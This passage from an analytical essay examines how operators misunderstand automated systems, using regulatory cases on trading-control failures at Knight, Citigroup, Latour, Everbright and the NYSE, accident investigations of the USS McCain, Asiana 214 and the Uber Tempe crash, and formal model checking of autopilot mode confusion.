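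The list was also incomplete and partly wrong. An early version left out the Electronic Trading Group, a major source of Knight's orders. Another desk was missing until July 2012, although it had already made a mistake that cost nearly $7.5 million. In October 2011, that desk kept using test data after a weekend exercise and sent out quotes based on the data when trading began on Monday. Knight changed the controls on the system involved and added an item to a checklist, but it did not ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders for some other reason.

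### Rule 15c3-5 and the chief executive's certificate

The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010, and most of it took effect the following July. It applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange. They must have controls that block erroneous or duplicate orders and orders that would take the firm past a preset, firm-wide capital limit. They must keep a written description of these controls and review their effectiveness at least once a year. The adopting release, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (Federal Register, 2010), adds that only authorised people may use the trading systems and that, with limited exceptions, the controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control".

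The rule requires limits on the total as well as on single orders. Every year the chief executive must certify in writing that the controls comply, which creates a record of what a senior person believes about those limits. British rules on algorithmic trading now require similar limits.

Knight's chief executive signed his certificate in March 2012. The SEC held that it was defective because it stated only that Knight had "processes" in place to comply with the rule, not that the controls did comply. The wording was accidental, and the chief executive, who did not notice it, thought he was certifying compliance. Eight senior employees had signed supporting statements with a similar error, and they also believed that Knight complied.

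The drafting error seems the less serious problem. A correctly worded certificate would have met the formal requirement but still been false, because the firm had no automatic stop tied to its total exposure. The chief executive also knew when he signed that staff were still revising the description of the controls. The useful finding for the study of authority gaps is that nine senior people sincerely held the same mistaken belief. Enforcement records seldom establish a belief so directly.

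The case was the first under the rule. Knight paid $12 million and agreed to have an independent consultant review its software development, controls and plans for handling incidents.

### Citigroup's basket order

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London firm wanted to sell $58 million of European shares but instead created an order for $444 billion. Two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), investigated. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units of a share index instead of the field for their value. Each unit was worth about $7,684.

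The order system, PTE, had a field that normally displayed the value of the whole basket of shares. That morning a data feed was unavailable, so the software used a price of minus one and displayed −58,000,000. The trader was expecting 58 million and continued. PTE then listed 711 warnings in a single window, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader could cancel everything or override all the "soft" warnings with one click, and chose to override.

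| Limit in PTE | Level | Could the trader override it? |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the order in one stock | $50 million | Yes |
| Order in one stock, as a share of its average daily volume | 30 per cent | Yes |
| Value of the whole basket | $100 million | Yes |
| Value of the order in one stock | $2 billion | No |
| Number of shares in one stock | 200 million | No |
| Value of the whole basket | None in London, $4 billion in New York | The block was missing |

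The warning about the whole basket was the most relevant one, but it included no figure because market data was lacking. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) adds that this warning was at the bottom of the list.

The two limits that the trader could not override stopped 58 orders worth $248 billion. A final window showed the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". Further controls in the bank's trading algorithms blocked or suspended most of the rest. The trader noticed a strange figure in a risk report at 09:07 and cancelled the order at 09:10, after the bank had sold $1.4 billion of shares. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million.

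The missing block follows the same pattern as the share-trading example at the start. With a limit of $2 billion per stock, a basket of 349 stocks could total up to $698 billion, more than the mistaken order, unless the limit on share numbers reduced it. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard limit on the whole basket since May 2013, but the bank had not extended it to the European version of PTE. The FCA found that this limit would have prevented the incident.

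The trader's typing error was a mistake about the order rather than the system, so it was not itself an authority gap. The desk's managers had a gap if they thought a basket limit existed, but neither regulator reports what they thought. Internal auditors had recognised part of the weakness in August 2020, when they reported that nobody monitored whether traders' overrides of the soft limits in PTE were appropriate. In that respect, Citigroup's problem was that it was slow to fix a known fault.

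Other incidents in the PRA's notice are clearer examples of *unrecognised authority*. Between January 2020 and February 2021, traders changed a limit on the size of electronic quotes about 985 times, including 31 increases, without knowing they needed approval. In January 2021 the business asked technologists to switch off a check in the order router because another system already performed it. A software bug switched off three other controls, including the one against duplicate orders.

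In May that year the router began sending about 600 orders a second for a single stock. The exchange discovered the abnormal flow. By the time Citigroup's staff stopped the flow, the router had generated 1,066,493 orders, about half an hour's worth at that rate. The bank's monitoring staff had not seen the problem because the control, which had been off for months, could not notify them. To them, it looked the same as a working control that had detected no problems.

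Like Knight, Citigroup kept an inaccurate inventory of its controls. In 2022 outside reviewers found that the inventory listed an incorrect threshold for one control in the order router and omitted some of the controls in PTE.

### Latour Trading and its parent's code

The high-frequency trading firm Latour Trading sent its orders through software that engineers at its parent company, Tower Research, maintained for several trading teams. The SEC's *In the Matter of Latour Trading LLC* (2015) describes how a change to that software caused Latour to unknowingly break the law for 15 months.

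American rules generally forbid an exchange to trade at a worse price than one displayed on another exchange. Intermarket sweep orders are an exception. The exchange can fill them at once because the sender promises that it has also sent orders to take the better prices elsewhere. Latour could not send orders directly to three of the exchanges, so it sent those orders to the exchange operator BATS with an instruction to forward them.

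In June 2011 a Tower engineer changed the shared code at the request of another trading team and removed some lines he considered inefficient. Latour's forwarding instruction depended on those lines. After the new version reached Latour in July, BATS received the orders without a destination and either filled them itself or cancelled them, so Latour's promise to the other exchanges was often false.

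Latour knew that changes to the shared code could affect it, and its change management procedure required Tower's engineers to tell it about any change that might affect its orders. The engineer did not understand the new message format well enough to see that his change would affect Latour's orders, so he did not report it. The procedure relied on the engineer's own judgement and had no way to catch a mistake.

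Several of Latour's checks should have revealed the fault. The firm had confirmed with BATS in June that a sample of orders reached the right exchanges, but it did not repeat the test as the installation continued. Its surveillance examined orders before Tower's software translated them, so it did not check the orders that were actually sent. The execution reports from BATS named the exchange where each trade took place, but Latour did not use that information.

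A "failsafe" in Latour's software also did not work as intended. The software sometimes ignored a displayed price on the assumption that an earlier order had probably already taken it. The failsafe was meant to end that assumption after one second, but the code checked the time only when a price update arrived, so the assumption could last much longer. Latour relied on the failsafe for almost three years, assuming that it worked.

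In October 2012 the brokerage industry's self-regulator asked Latour about some of the trades. Latour found the coding fault while preparing its reply and corrected it within hours. By then the fault had produced about 9.3 million improper orders. Other errors brought the total to 12.6 million, and Latour made about $2.8 million from these orders in trading profits and exchange rebates. Knight's losses revealed its fault on the day it appeared, but Latour saw nothing in its accounts that would have prompted it to look for one. The SEC found that Latour lacked the direct and exclusive control that Rule 15c3-5 requires.

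### Everbright Securities

On 16 August 2013 the Chinese broker Everbright Securities mistakenly sent orders to buy 23.4 billion yuan of shares, and 7.27 billion yuan of those orders went through. The Shanghai index rose 5.96 per cent in about two minutes. A spokesperson for the China Securities Regulatory Commission, quoted in WatersTechnology's *CSRC Widens Everbright Glitch Probe*, blamed "program call errors and quota control failure" in the firm's trading system.

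The most detailed account of the error is a secondary one, Peking University's *光大乌龙指* ("Everbright's fat finger"). A trader asked a programmer how to use the function for re-sending orders, and the programmer pressed the button to demonstrate. The order should have bought 24 stocks, but the software called the wrong function and ordered 24 whole baskets of shares, each worth about a billion yuan. It generated 26,082 orders in two seconds. The trader was authorised to trade only 80 million yuan, about a three-hundredth of the total, but another bug prevented this limit from stopping the orders. The firm's central risk system did not cover the desk, so the risk department knew nothing about it.

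The Shanghai Stock Exchange had no limit that would have stopped Everbright's orders. According to its *SSE Q&A on "Incident of Everbright Securities" on August 16*, each order individually complied with its price and quantity rules, and the exchange did not check in advance whether a broker had enough funds for its own purchases. Exchange staff identified Everbright's account within about a minute and telephoned the firm, but the managers they reached were either out of the office or did not know enough to explain. The exchange also said that outsiders find it hard to tell a mistaken quantity from a large intentional order.

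The regulator fined Everbright 523.3 million yuan and banned four executives from the industry for life, according to Shanghai Daily's *Everbright slapped with record fine* (2013). Its findings included insider trading, because Everbright sold part of its position later that day before properly disclosing the error. One of the four, Yang, challenged his penalty in court and lost, Asian Legal Business reported. He argued that the trading error was not inside information and that the later trades were normal hedging. The dispute was about the firm's conduct after the error, so it did little to test the account of the software.

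### The New York Stock Exchange in 2026

On 6 March 2026 the SEC announced settled charges against the New York Stock Exchange, which had failed to hold opening auctions for more than 2,800 securities on the morning of 24 January 2023. Markets Media's *SEC Fines NYSE $9m for Opening Auction Glitch* (2026) reports that the exchange had inadvertently run its primary and backup systems at the same time, so the primary system treated the auctions as already held.

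Brokers who had sent orders for those auctions were relying on the system to run them, which it was not going to do in its current state. Trading paused across the market in 84 of the securities, and thousands of trades were cancelled, according to Bloomberg's *NYSE to Pay SEC $9 Million Tied to 2023 Market Outage Turmoil* (2026). "Inadvertently" suggests that the exchange's staff did not know that both systems were running, but it doesn't show whether they knew what would happen if both ran. The settlement came more than three years after the event.

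### Facts agreed in a settlement

Knight, Latour and the New York Stock Exchange all settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. Foot Anstey's *Enforcement Watch* notes that Citigroup went further and did not dispute the British regulators' findings. It received a 30 per cent reduction in both fines for settling. A firm that settles may accept a description it would have contested at trial, and may also bargain for milder wording. The findings about the machines are probably still sound, because both sides could check them against order records and code. The explanations of why people acted as they did deserve more caution.

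Legal terms can also mislead a reader looking for evidence of what people believed. The SEC found that Knight broke the rule "willfully". In American securities law, this means only that Knight knew what it was doing, even if it didn't know it was breaking a rule. The finding is therefore compatible with the sincere mistake of the chief executive and his eight colleagues.

The SEC's order shows that Knight as a firm misunderstood its router. It does not always show what individual employees believed, because the SEC did not have to establish who decided in 2003 to keep Power Peg, or whether anyone in 2012 remembered that the counter had moved.

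These records also contain no comparison group. Power Peg sat unused on Knight's servers for nine years, seven of them without a working counter, and harmed no one in that time. Other brokers may have had similar code that never ran, and field studies of software are needed to find out how common unused flags and partial releases are. The SEC dated Knight's breach of the market access rule from 14 July 2011 at the latest, more than a year before the loss, but it brought no case against any firm under that rule until October 2013.

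## Accident investigations: control that changed during operation

Most 737 MAX pilots and the staff of Knight Capital misunderstood their systems before anything went wrong. In other accidents, the operators are roughly right at first, but then the system changes mode or control passes to another station, and they keep acting on their earlier understanding, so E changes but U does not. Engineers can draw such a system as a state machine, but accident investigators have to work backwards from recordings and damage to find when the operators' understanding stopped matching the system. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has investigated three accidents that fit this description to varying degrees, involving a destroyer, an airliner and a self-driving test car.

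### USS John S. McCain, 2017

On the destroyer USS John S. McCain, a sailor steered from a bridge station called the helm. A second bridge station, the lee helm, could take over the throttles, which set the speed of the ship's two propeller shafts. A third station, aft steering, could also take over the rudder. The NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* reports that the control system had a safeguard against moving the steering between stations by accident, but that the crew was using "backup manual mode", which removed it.

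Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the ship was overtaking a tanker in a busy lane of the Singapore Strait when the commanding officer ordered the lee helm to take over the throttles. The Navy later found that this shift was unplanned and that he did not clearly announce it, The Maritime Executive reported. Steering also went to the lee helm. In findings that PassageMaker reprinted, the NTSB concluded that the lee helm had probably taken the steering without any action at the helm.

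The helmsman reported that he had lost steering, and the senior officers did not question him. Steering was available the whole time from a different station. The destroyer needed some starboard rudder to hold its heading. Because the bridge team thought the rudder was not working, they did not apply any, and the ship began to swing to port, towards the tanker.

The crew controlled the steering and throttles through touch screens. The NTSB concluded that the design of these screens "increased the likelihood of the operator errors that led to the collision" (quoted by gCaptain). According to the Naval Safety Command's *TDINSH USS John S McCain Collision 21Aug17*, the aft steering station already had an indicated rudder position of 33 degrees left. The sailor there did not know this, and when he took control to help, the rudder swung hard left. The two shafts were turning at different speeds,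 which tightened the turn. Control moved between stations several more times.

The ships collided at 5:24 a.m. Ten of the destroyer's sailors died and 48 were injured, according to the NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* (2019). Singapore's official inquiry, the Transport Safety Investigation Bureau's *Collision Between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018), found that the tanker's officers saw the destroyer turn and wrongly presumed it would pass safely ahead. The collision came within three minutes of the turn.

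This was mainly a case of *unrecognised authority*. In backup manual mode, one station could take over the steering without agreement from the person at the other, and the bridge crew evidently did not have this possibility in mind. The term fits MCAS better, because here a sailor, not software, probably started the transfer. There was also briefly an *assumed function*, because the helmsman expected his controls to move the rudder.

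The evidence that the crew did not understand the system is stronger than usual. The US Navy found that several people on watch lacked basic knowledge of how control of steering and thrust moved between stations. It also says that nobody on the bridge team, including the commanding officer, had been properly trained to use the console when steering failed. The crew did not press the console's emergency button, which would have returned control to the helm.

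### Asiana 214, 2013

An airliner's autothrottle sets engine power by moving the thrust levers. On the Boeing 777 that flew as Asiana 214 on 6 July 2013, it controlled airspeed in some modes and not in others. Air traffic control had told the crew to maintain 180 knots until five nautical miles from the runway at San Francisco, where the aircraft was well above the normal descent path. The pilot flying wanted to descend faster. SKYbrary's *B772, San Francisco CA USA, 2013*, an entry in an online aviation safety reference, describes how his next actions took the autothrottle through three modes.

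| What the pilot did | Autothrottle mode | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | SPD | The autothrottle controlled airspeed |
| Selected "flight level change" in order to descend | THR | The aircraft began to climb |
| Disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers to idle | HOLD | The autothrottle no longer controlled airspeed |

Flight level change takes an aircraft to the altitude the crew has selected. This crew had earlier selected 3,000 feet, the height to climb to if they abandoned the landing, and the aircraft was already below 2,000. When the pilot chose flight level change in order to descend, the aircraft therefore began to climb. He reacted naturally to stop the climb, but his action also turned off the speed control, which he had not intended. He then lowered the nose.

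From that point the autothrottle, now in HOLD mode, did not add power as the aircraft slowed, which it would have done in SPD mode. The NTSB's probable cause, as quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, included the pilot's "unintended deactivation of automatic airspeed control". The word "unintended" implies that he still expected the autothrottle to control the speed while he dealt with the descent.

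The cockpit displays showed both the change to HOLD and the airspeed. According to SKYbrary, none of the three pilots (one flying, one monitoring him and one observing) noted the new mode. The aviation news service AIN reported that the monitoring pilot had probably also missed the earlier selection of flight level change, because he was waiting for the aircraft to slow down enough to extend the flaps further. He wanted the airspeed to fall at that stage, so this first sign of trouble looked normal to him.

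AIN also describes how the crew could have restored the autothrottle's control of speed but did not. Asiana's procedure for a visual approach was to switch off both pilots' flight directors, which display steering guidance, at the same time. This would have reset the autothrottle. A pilot could easily follow or neglect that procedure without realising that a display switch affected engine power.

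The crew recognised that the aircraft was too low and slow but delayed abandoning the landing, and the aircraft struck the seawall in front of the runway. Three of the 291 passengers died, according to the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014).

Automatic speed control was an assumed function because it was still in the pilot's U after it had dropped out of E. He may not have known that the autothrottle was in HOLD, or he may have known the mode and misunderstood what it did. Nobody noted the change, which favours the first explanation. Christopher Hart, then the NTSB's acting chairman, pointed more towards the second when he said that the crew relied on automated systems "without fully understanding how they interacted" (quoted in Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2014). The NTSB also found that Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had described these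 systems inadequately. The distinction matters because a more conspicuous display would help a pilot who missed a mode change much more than one who misunderstood the mode.

### The Uber test car in Tempe, 2018

Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) tested its automated driving system in modified Volvo XC90s in Tempe, Arizona. The system did all the driving on mapped routes, while one employee, the "vehicle operator", sat at the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The cars also had Volvo's emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) explains that this braking was active when a person drove and switched off automatically when Uber's system took over. Volvo and ATG considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same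 frequencies and the car's brake module had no way to choose between conflicting commands.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a little over 19 minutes before the crash, Uber's automated driving system disengaged and the operator took the wheel. She re-engaged it about ten seconds later. The Volvo's emergency braking was available during those ten seconds, and re-engaging Uber's system turned it off again.

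Uber's replacement had tighter limits. The system treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. It then suppressed braking, without alerting the operator, for one second or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. ATG had added this delay to prevent false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres. If the car could still avoid the collision within its limits after that second, it braked as hard as they allowed. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually, as it would not brake hard just to soften an impact.

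| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What the system took the pedestrian for | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | A vehicle | Predicted no conflict |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | An unknown object | Treated it as stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | About 44.7 | A vehicle and an unknown object by turns | Predicted that it would stay still or drive along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | A bicycle | Treated it as stationary |
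| 1.5 | 43.8 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | A bicycle, fully in the car's path | Recognised an emergency and suppressed braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | A bicycle | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |

The pedestrian was pushing a bicycle across the road. Each time the system changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it never detected that she was crossing. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph and killed her.

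The limits on braking probably mattered as much as the one-second delay, which has attracted the most attention. Building up from no braking to the maximum took 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds, and the system recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Braking at once would have made the impact slower without preventing it. In Volvo's simulations, its own system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed that the sensors worked ideally. However, in a closed-course test by Thatcham Research in Britain, using a dummy pushing a bicycle, a standard XC90 stopped in time or slowed down considerably.

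The tablet beside the operator displayed the route and the car's movement, but she received no alert that the car had detected an obstacle and was suppressing its braking. She was also not watching the road. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down towards it for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. She looked up about a second before impact, roughly when the suppression began.

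E did not include hard braking in an emergency, so for anyone who counted on it, it was an assumed function. It is uncertain whether the operator did. She had completed three weeks of training that covered the system's limitations and had travelled the route 73 times in automated mode, and the NTSB ruled out her knowledge of the system as a factor. It attributed her distraction to automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that rarely fails. That is closer to over-trust than to a false belief about the brakes. She may have known that the car would not brake hard in an emergency, but not expected to need it to that night.

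ATG's design also rested on a mistaken assumption, that the operator would do what the car would not. About five months before the crash, ATG had gone from two people in each car to one. By the time testing resumed in December 2018, it had changed its radar frequencies so that the Volvo's emergency braking could stay on, and had allowed its own system to brake to reduce the force of an impact. It later phased out the suppression. With these changes, an operator who assumes that the car will brake for a pedestrian is less likely to be wrong, regardless of what she was told in training.

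### Is "mode confusion" only hindsight?

One objection to these accounts is that they rely on hindsight. An investigator who knows how the flight or voyage ended looks for a mismatch between the machine's state and the crew's actions, and calls it "mode confusion". Almost any accident with automation contains such a mismatch, so the label nearly always fits and explains little. The Asiana pilots did not experience the approach as a mode problem. They were too high and were waiting for a flap setting, and the word HOLD on the display seemed important only after the crash.

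The objection holds for some of the findings. The NTSB lists the bridge team's "loss of situation awareness" as a contributing factor in the McCain collision, which mostly restates that the team did not know what was going on. The NTSB also found that pressing the emergency button would probably have prevented the collision. That may well be true of the steering system, but it assumes the crew knew which remedy it needed, and this crew lacked proper training for a steering failure.

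Hindsight can also bias a measurement, as it did in the Tempe investigation. Police drove the same car towards an officer who stood in the road with a bicycle. The driver, who was going 5 mph and presumably knew that someone would be there, could see her from 637 feet away. The NTSB made a more careful calculation that allowed for the curve before the crash site, where drivers don't usually look beyond their lane. The agency concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start reacting. That was enough time to avoid the crash, but the calculation can't establish that a particular person would have used it after dozens of uneventful laps.

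Other findings don't depend on the outcome. HOLD would have left the airspeed uncontrolled even if Asiana 214 had landed safely, and Boeing's description of it would have been just as inadequate. The Navy could have tested its sailors on the transfer of steering a week before the collision and found that they understood it just as poorly. A claim of mode confusion is credible to the extent that it rests on such evidence. By that standard, the McCain case is the strongest of the three and the Tempe case is the weakest.

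The cause of an accident is more open to dispute than the facts about the machine. The three inquiries into the McCain collision largely agree on how the ship came to turn, but emphasise different failures. The NTSB gave the Navy's lack of oversight as the probable cause. The Maritime Executive summarises the Navy's explanation as failures of training, seamanship and command culture. The Transport Safety Investigation Bureau wrote of missteps after the transfer of propulsion control. A researcher counting "mode errors" across accident reports might include or exclude this collision, depending on which report she read.

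### Mode errors in accident and incident data

Such counts exist for aviation. In 2013 a working group of the FAA and the industry published a report on flight path management systems, which are the autopilots, autothrottles and flight computers that control where an aircraft goes and how fast. The group found that pilots still commonly had trouble selecting, tracking and understanding modes. Because the group studied many events, its conclusion is more secure than one drawn from Asiana 214 alone, and it shows that the problem is not limited to one airline or one type of aircraft.

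Such data cannot show how dangerous a mode error is. They give the share of accidents that involved a mode error, whereas a pilot or regulator would like to know the share of mode errors that lead to an accident. The two are related by Bayes' rule:

P(accident | mode error) = P(mode error | accident) × P(accident) ÷ P(mode error)

Accident files can supply the first term on the right, and traffic statistics can supply the second. The missing denominator is the last term, the proportion of all flights on which a crew loses track of a mode, including flights where this has no consequences.

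In an invented example, 50 million flights result in 100 accidents, 30 of which involve a mode error. How dangerous mode errors look depends on how often crews make them. If crews make them on one flight in a thousand, 30 of those 50,000 flights end in an accident, or about one in 1,700, compared with about one in 714,000 for the remaining flights. Mode errors then look extremely dangerous. If crews make them on 30 per cent of flights, the accident rate is one in 500,000 with or without a mode error, and the errors look harmless.

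Incident reports do not fill this gap, because a crew has to notice a mode error before reporting it. If an autothrottle stops controlling speed for twenty seconds and then resumes while everyone is looking at the runway, no one will report it. Cockpit observers on ordinary flights can help, since they know how many flights they have watched. But they only see what pilots do, so they will usually miss a mistaken belief that does not affect anyone's actions on that flight.

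The same problem applies at sea and on the road. gCaptain reports that the McCain's bridge system ran for years without a major incident, but there could have been very few accidental transfers of steering in that time, or a great many that sailors quietly corrected. ATG's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, but that figure doesn't show how often the system suppressed its brakes in an emergency.

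ATG could have counted how many of its operators used phones while driving, because cameras filmed them. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it identified 18 who had broken its rule against using phones. But it usually checked the video only after someone had reported a possible violation, and it kept no record of the checks that found nothing. The company employed 254 operators in Tempe alone, and it could not have known what share of the offenders the 18 were.

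## Formal models of the machine and of the operator's picture of it

Accident investigators usually find an authority gap after it has done harm, but a computer can search for one earlier if someone writes down how the machine changes state and how its operator thinks it does. *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) shows how this works for an airliner's autopilot.

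A formal model describes the machine as a list of states and the events that move it from one state to another. These events include operator actions, such as pressing a button, and events that happen without the operator, such as reaching an altitude. The operator's picture of the machine takes the same form but has fewer states, since nobody needs every internal detail to work a machine. In model checking, a program starts the two descriptions together, gives both the same events, and continues until it has tried every event in every pair of states it can reach. A test pilot in a simulator behaves more like an airline pilot than any list of states does, but can fly only a small fraction of the possible sequences. The program covers all of them, but only for simplified models of the machine and the pilot.

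An operator's picture of the machine can be coarse and still be correct. A single state in the picture can stand for several states of the machine, provided that the operator never needs to tell them apart.

### Error, blocking and augmenting states

Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann, who have compared models of the machine with models of the operator's picture of it for autopilots and other devices, distinguish three faults. Each corresponds to a difference between what the machine can do in its present state (E) and what the operator believes it can do in that state (U).

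| Fault | What is wrong | Difference between the sets |
|---|---|---|
| Error state | The operator thinks the machine is in one mode, but it is in another | Usually both, since the operator expects the wrong behaviour |
| Blocking state | An action is available that the operator does not know about | E minus U: *unrecognised authority* |
| Augmenting state | The operator believes in an action that is not available | U minus E: an *assumed function* |

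### A worked example: an altitude-hold device

Suppose a simple device makes an aircraft climb to an altitude the pilot has selected and then holds it there. The device raises and lowers the nose but leaves engine power to the pilot. If there is too little power, the aircraft slows while the device holds the altitude, so the designers have added a protection against low speed.

| State | What the device does | Event | Next state |
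|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Nothing | The pilot presses "engage" | Climb |
| Climb | Climbs towards the selected altitude | The aircraft gets close to it | Level-off |
| Level-off | Gradually ends the climb | The aircraft reaches the altitude | Hold |
| Hold | Keeps the altitude | The pilot selects a higher one | Climb |
| Hold | Keeps the altitude | Airspeed falls below a minimum | Sink |
| Sink | Lowers the nose to regain speed | The pilot presses "resume" | Climb |

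A "disengage" button returns the device to Off from any state. In Sink, the device ignores a newly selected altitude.

The pilot's picture has only three states: off, climbing and holding. She knows how to engage and disengage the device, expects a climb to end at the selected altitude, and knows that selecting a higher altitude will start another climb. Her picture does not include the automatic change from Hold to Sink or the "resume" button, which works only in Sink. Running the two descriptions together gives these pairs.

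| Event | Machine | Picture | Do they match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Off | Off | Yes |
| The pilot presses "engage" | Climb | Climbing | Yes |
| The aircraft gets close to the altitude | Level-off | Climbing | Yes, at a coarser level |
| The aircraft reaches the altitude | Hold | Holding | Yes |
| Airspeed falls below the minimum | Sink | Holding | **No** |
| The pilot selects a higher altitude | Sink | Climbing | No |

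Of the 15 possible pairs of five machine states and three picture states, only these six can arise if the pilot takes only the actions in her picture. The descriptions diverge at the pair (Sink, Holding), where all three faults occur. The pair is an error state because the pilot thinks the device is holding altitude while the aircraft is descending. It is also blocking, because "Resume" would start a climb and she does not know that. It is augmenting as well, because she wrongly believes that selecting a higher altitude will make the aircraft climb. When she tries this, she reaches the last row, where she expects a climb but the aircraft is still descending.

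Adding Sink to her picture would fix it, as long as the cockpit shows her when the device enters that state. She still wouldn't need to know about Level-off. Several researchers have looked for the smallest picture that is safe in this sense. Heymann and Degani proposed a procedure that merges machine states until any further merging would create a mismatch, and Combéfis and Pecheur later automated it.

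### Rushby's study of an altitude deviation

Rushby's case came from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew realistic two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. One crew had clearance to climb to 5,000 feet. The captain set that altitude, which armed the autopilot's "capture" function to stop the climb there. Soon after the aircraft passed 4,000 feet, the autopilot automatically began to level off, and in doing so disarmed the capture. A tenth of a second later, the captain turned a wheel to adjust the rate of climb, which put the autopilot back into an ordinary climb with nothing to stop it. As the aircraft passed 5,000 feet, he remarked, "Oops, it didn't arm", and he intervened to level it off at about 5,500. The only sign that the autopilot would not stop the climb at 5,000 feet was a display window that had gone blank.

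Rushby described the autopilot with two variables. One was its pitch mode, which could be climbing at a set vertical speed, climbing at a set airspeed, levelling off or holding. The other was whether the capture was armed. A third variable stood for the pilot's picture and recorded whether she believed the climb would stop at the selected altitude. The pilot could select three of the modes or press the capture button, and the aircraft could approach or reach the altitude. Rushby left out the actual speeds and altitudes. He then required that, after every event,

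pilot expects a stop = (capture is armed OR autopilot is levelling off)

The checking program, Murφ, found a violation in about a quarter of a second. In the sequence it found, which is the one that surprised the captain, the pilot arms the capture, the aircraft approaches the altitude, and the pilot selects vertical speed.

Leveson and Palmer had found the problem by examining a specification by hand. They proposed keeping the capture armed until the autopilot was holding the new altitude. With that change, a pilot who adjusts the climb while the aircraft is levelling off no longer removes the limit, so the original deviation cannot happen. But when Rushby added the change to his model, Murφ found a new mismatch. If the pilot selected "hold" partway through a climb, the autopilot disarmed the capture while the pilot believed it was still armed. Leveson and Palmer had warned that their change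 might disturb other behaviour, but they had not reported this problem.

Rushby altered the design so that "hold" suspended the capture without disarming it. Using Murφ, he then found that a pilot who pressed the capture button again while the aircraft was levelling off would think she had cancelled the capture, but the autopilot would continue it. He made the button do nothing in that phase, and the next check found no mismatch in any of the model's seven reachable states.

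The last repair is weaker than it looks because the model assumes that the pilot knows the button has stopped working. In Rushby's code, the restriction on the button also stops her belief from changing when she presses it. A real pilot who did not know the button had stopped working would still expect it to work, and the final check could not find that augmenting state.

Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot by letting her belief about the capture flip at any time. In the corrected design, none of her actions led to a surprise if a light showed whether the capture was armed and she checked it before every action. However, the modelled pilot reads the light and acts in a single step. The captain in the simulator had a tenth of a second between the autopilot's change and his own action, so a light would have been a poor substitute for changing the autopilot.

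Rushby wrote that he had "no idea" whether his description matched the real DC-9 or MD-88 autopilots. His result is a proof about a small model. It explains how the surprise could arise, but it does not establish that the same repair would work in the aircraft.

### The method's record since

Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu reviewed the field in 2013 in *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*. By then researchers had compared machines with operators' pictures of them for autopilots, a cruise control and an automatic landing system. The models were mostly simple or abstract. Many of the successes reproduced known problems, including the MD-88 deviation and a fault in an older version of the Airbus A320's speed protection. Reproducing a known problem shows that the method can work, but the modeller already knows which details to keep in the model.

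In a more telling case from the review, Jan Bredereke modelled what callers know about achieving their goals and compared that model with a telephone system's features. People with call waiting know they can put a caller on hold, but some telephones do not allow this for emergency numbers. Someone who puts a friend on hold to call an ambulance therefore cannot put the emergency operator on hold to pass instructions back to the friend. In Degani and Heymann's terms, this is an augmenting state. Each feature is reasonable alone, so a designer who tested them separately would probably miss the problem.

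Other studies check the machine's display without modelling the operator's beliefs. A check of an infusion pump found that pressing a function key could replace the message that the pump was delivering medicine, even though delivery continued. Designers can use a violation of this kind to find where operators might become confused, but Bolton and colleagues point out that it does not establish that anyone will.

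Later work has tried to fill gaps left by the exhaustive search used in model checking. Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2013) combined model checking with agent-based simulation to look for automation surprises early in design, in *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation*. A model checker can show that a harmful sequence is possible but not how likely it is, so Bolton, Zheng and Kang added probabilities of human error to the calculation in *A formal method for including the probability of erroneous human task behavior*.

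### Obtaining the picture and limiting its size

A program has no direct access to the operator's picture of the machine. Rushby argues that designers need only a plausible picture, because they are looking for designs that invite mistakes, and that they can get one from training material or human-factors experts. In *Formal Verification of a Space System's User Interface with the IVY workbench*, Campos, Sousa and colleagues built their reference model of an interface from the system's operations manual.

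Comparing a system with its manual can reveal what even a diligent reader could not know. For example, comparing the 737 MAX with its original pilots' manual would have immediately shown that the manual did not describe MCAS. But a model of the operator's understanding based on the manual is a poor guide to what readers misunderstand or forget, because it assumes they remember every page. Donald Norman, whom Bolton and colleagues cite, observed that people's mental models are incomplete, unstable and hard for them to "run". Finding out what pilots actually believe requires experiments and surveys.

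The other difficulty is the number of states to search. A machine with n independent yes-or-no settings has 2ⁿ combinations, so twenty settings give about a million and forty give about 1.1 trillion. A million was manageable even in 2002, when Rushby described searches of tens of millions of states as routine. Each belief added to the operator's picture can multiply the number again. More efficient techniques avoid listing each state separately, but in 2013 Bolton and colleagues still put the limit at about half a dozen continuous quantities, such as speed.

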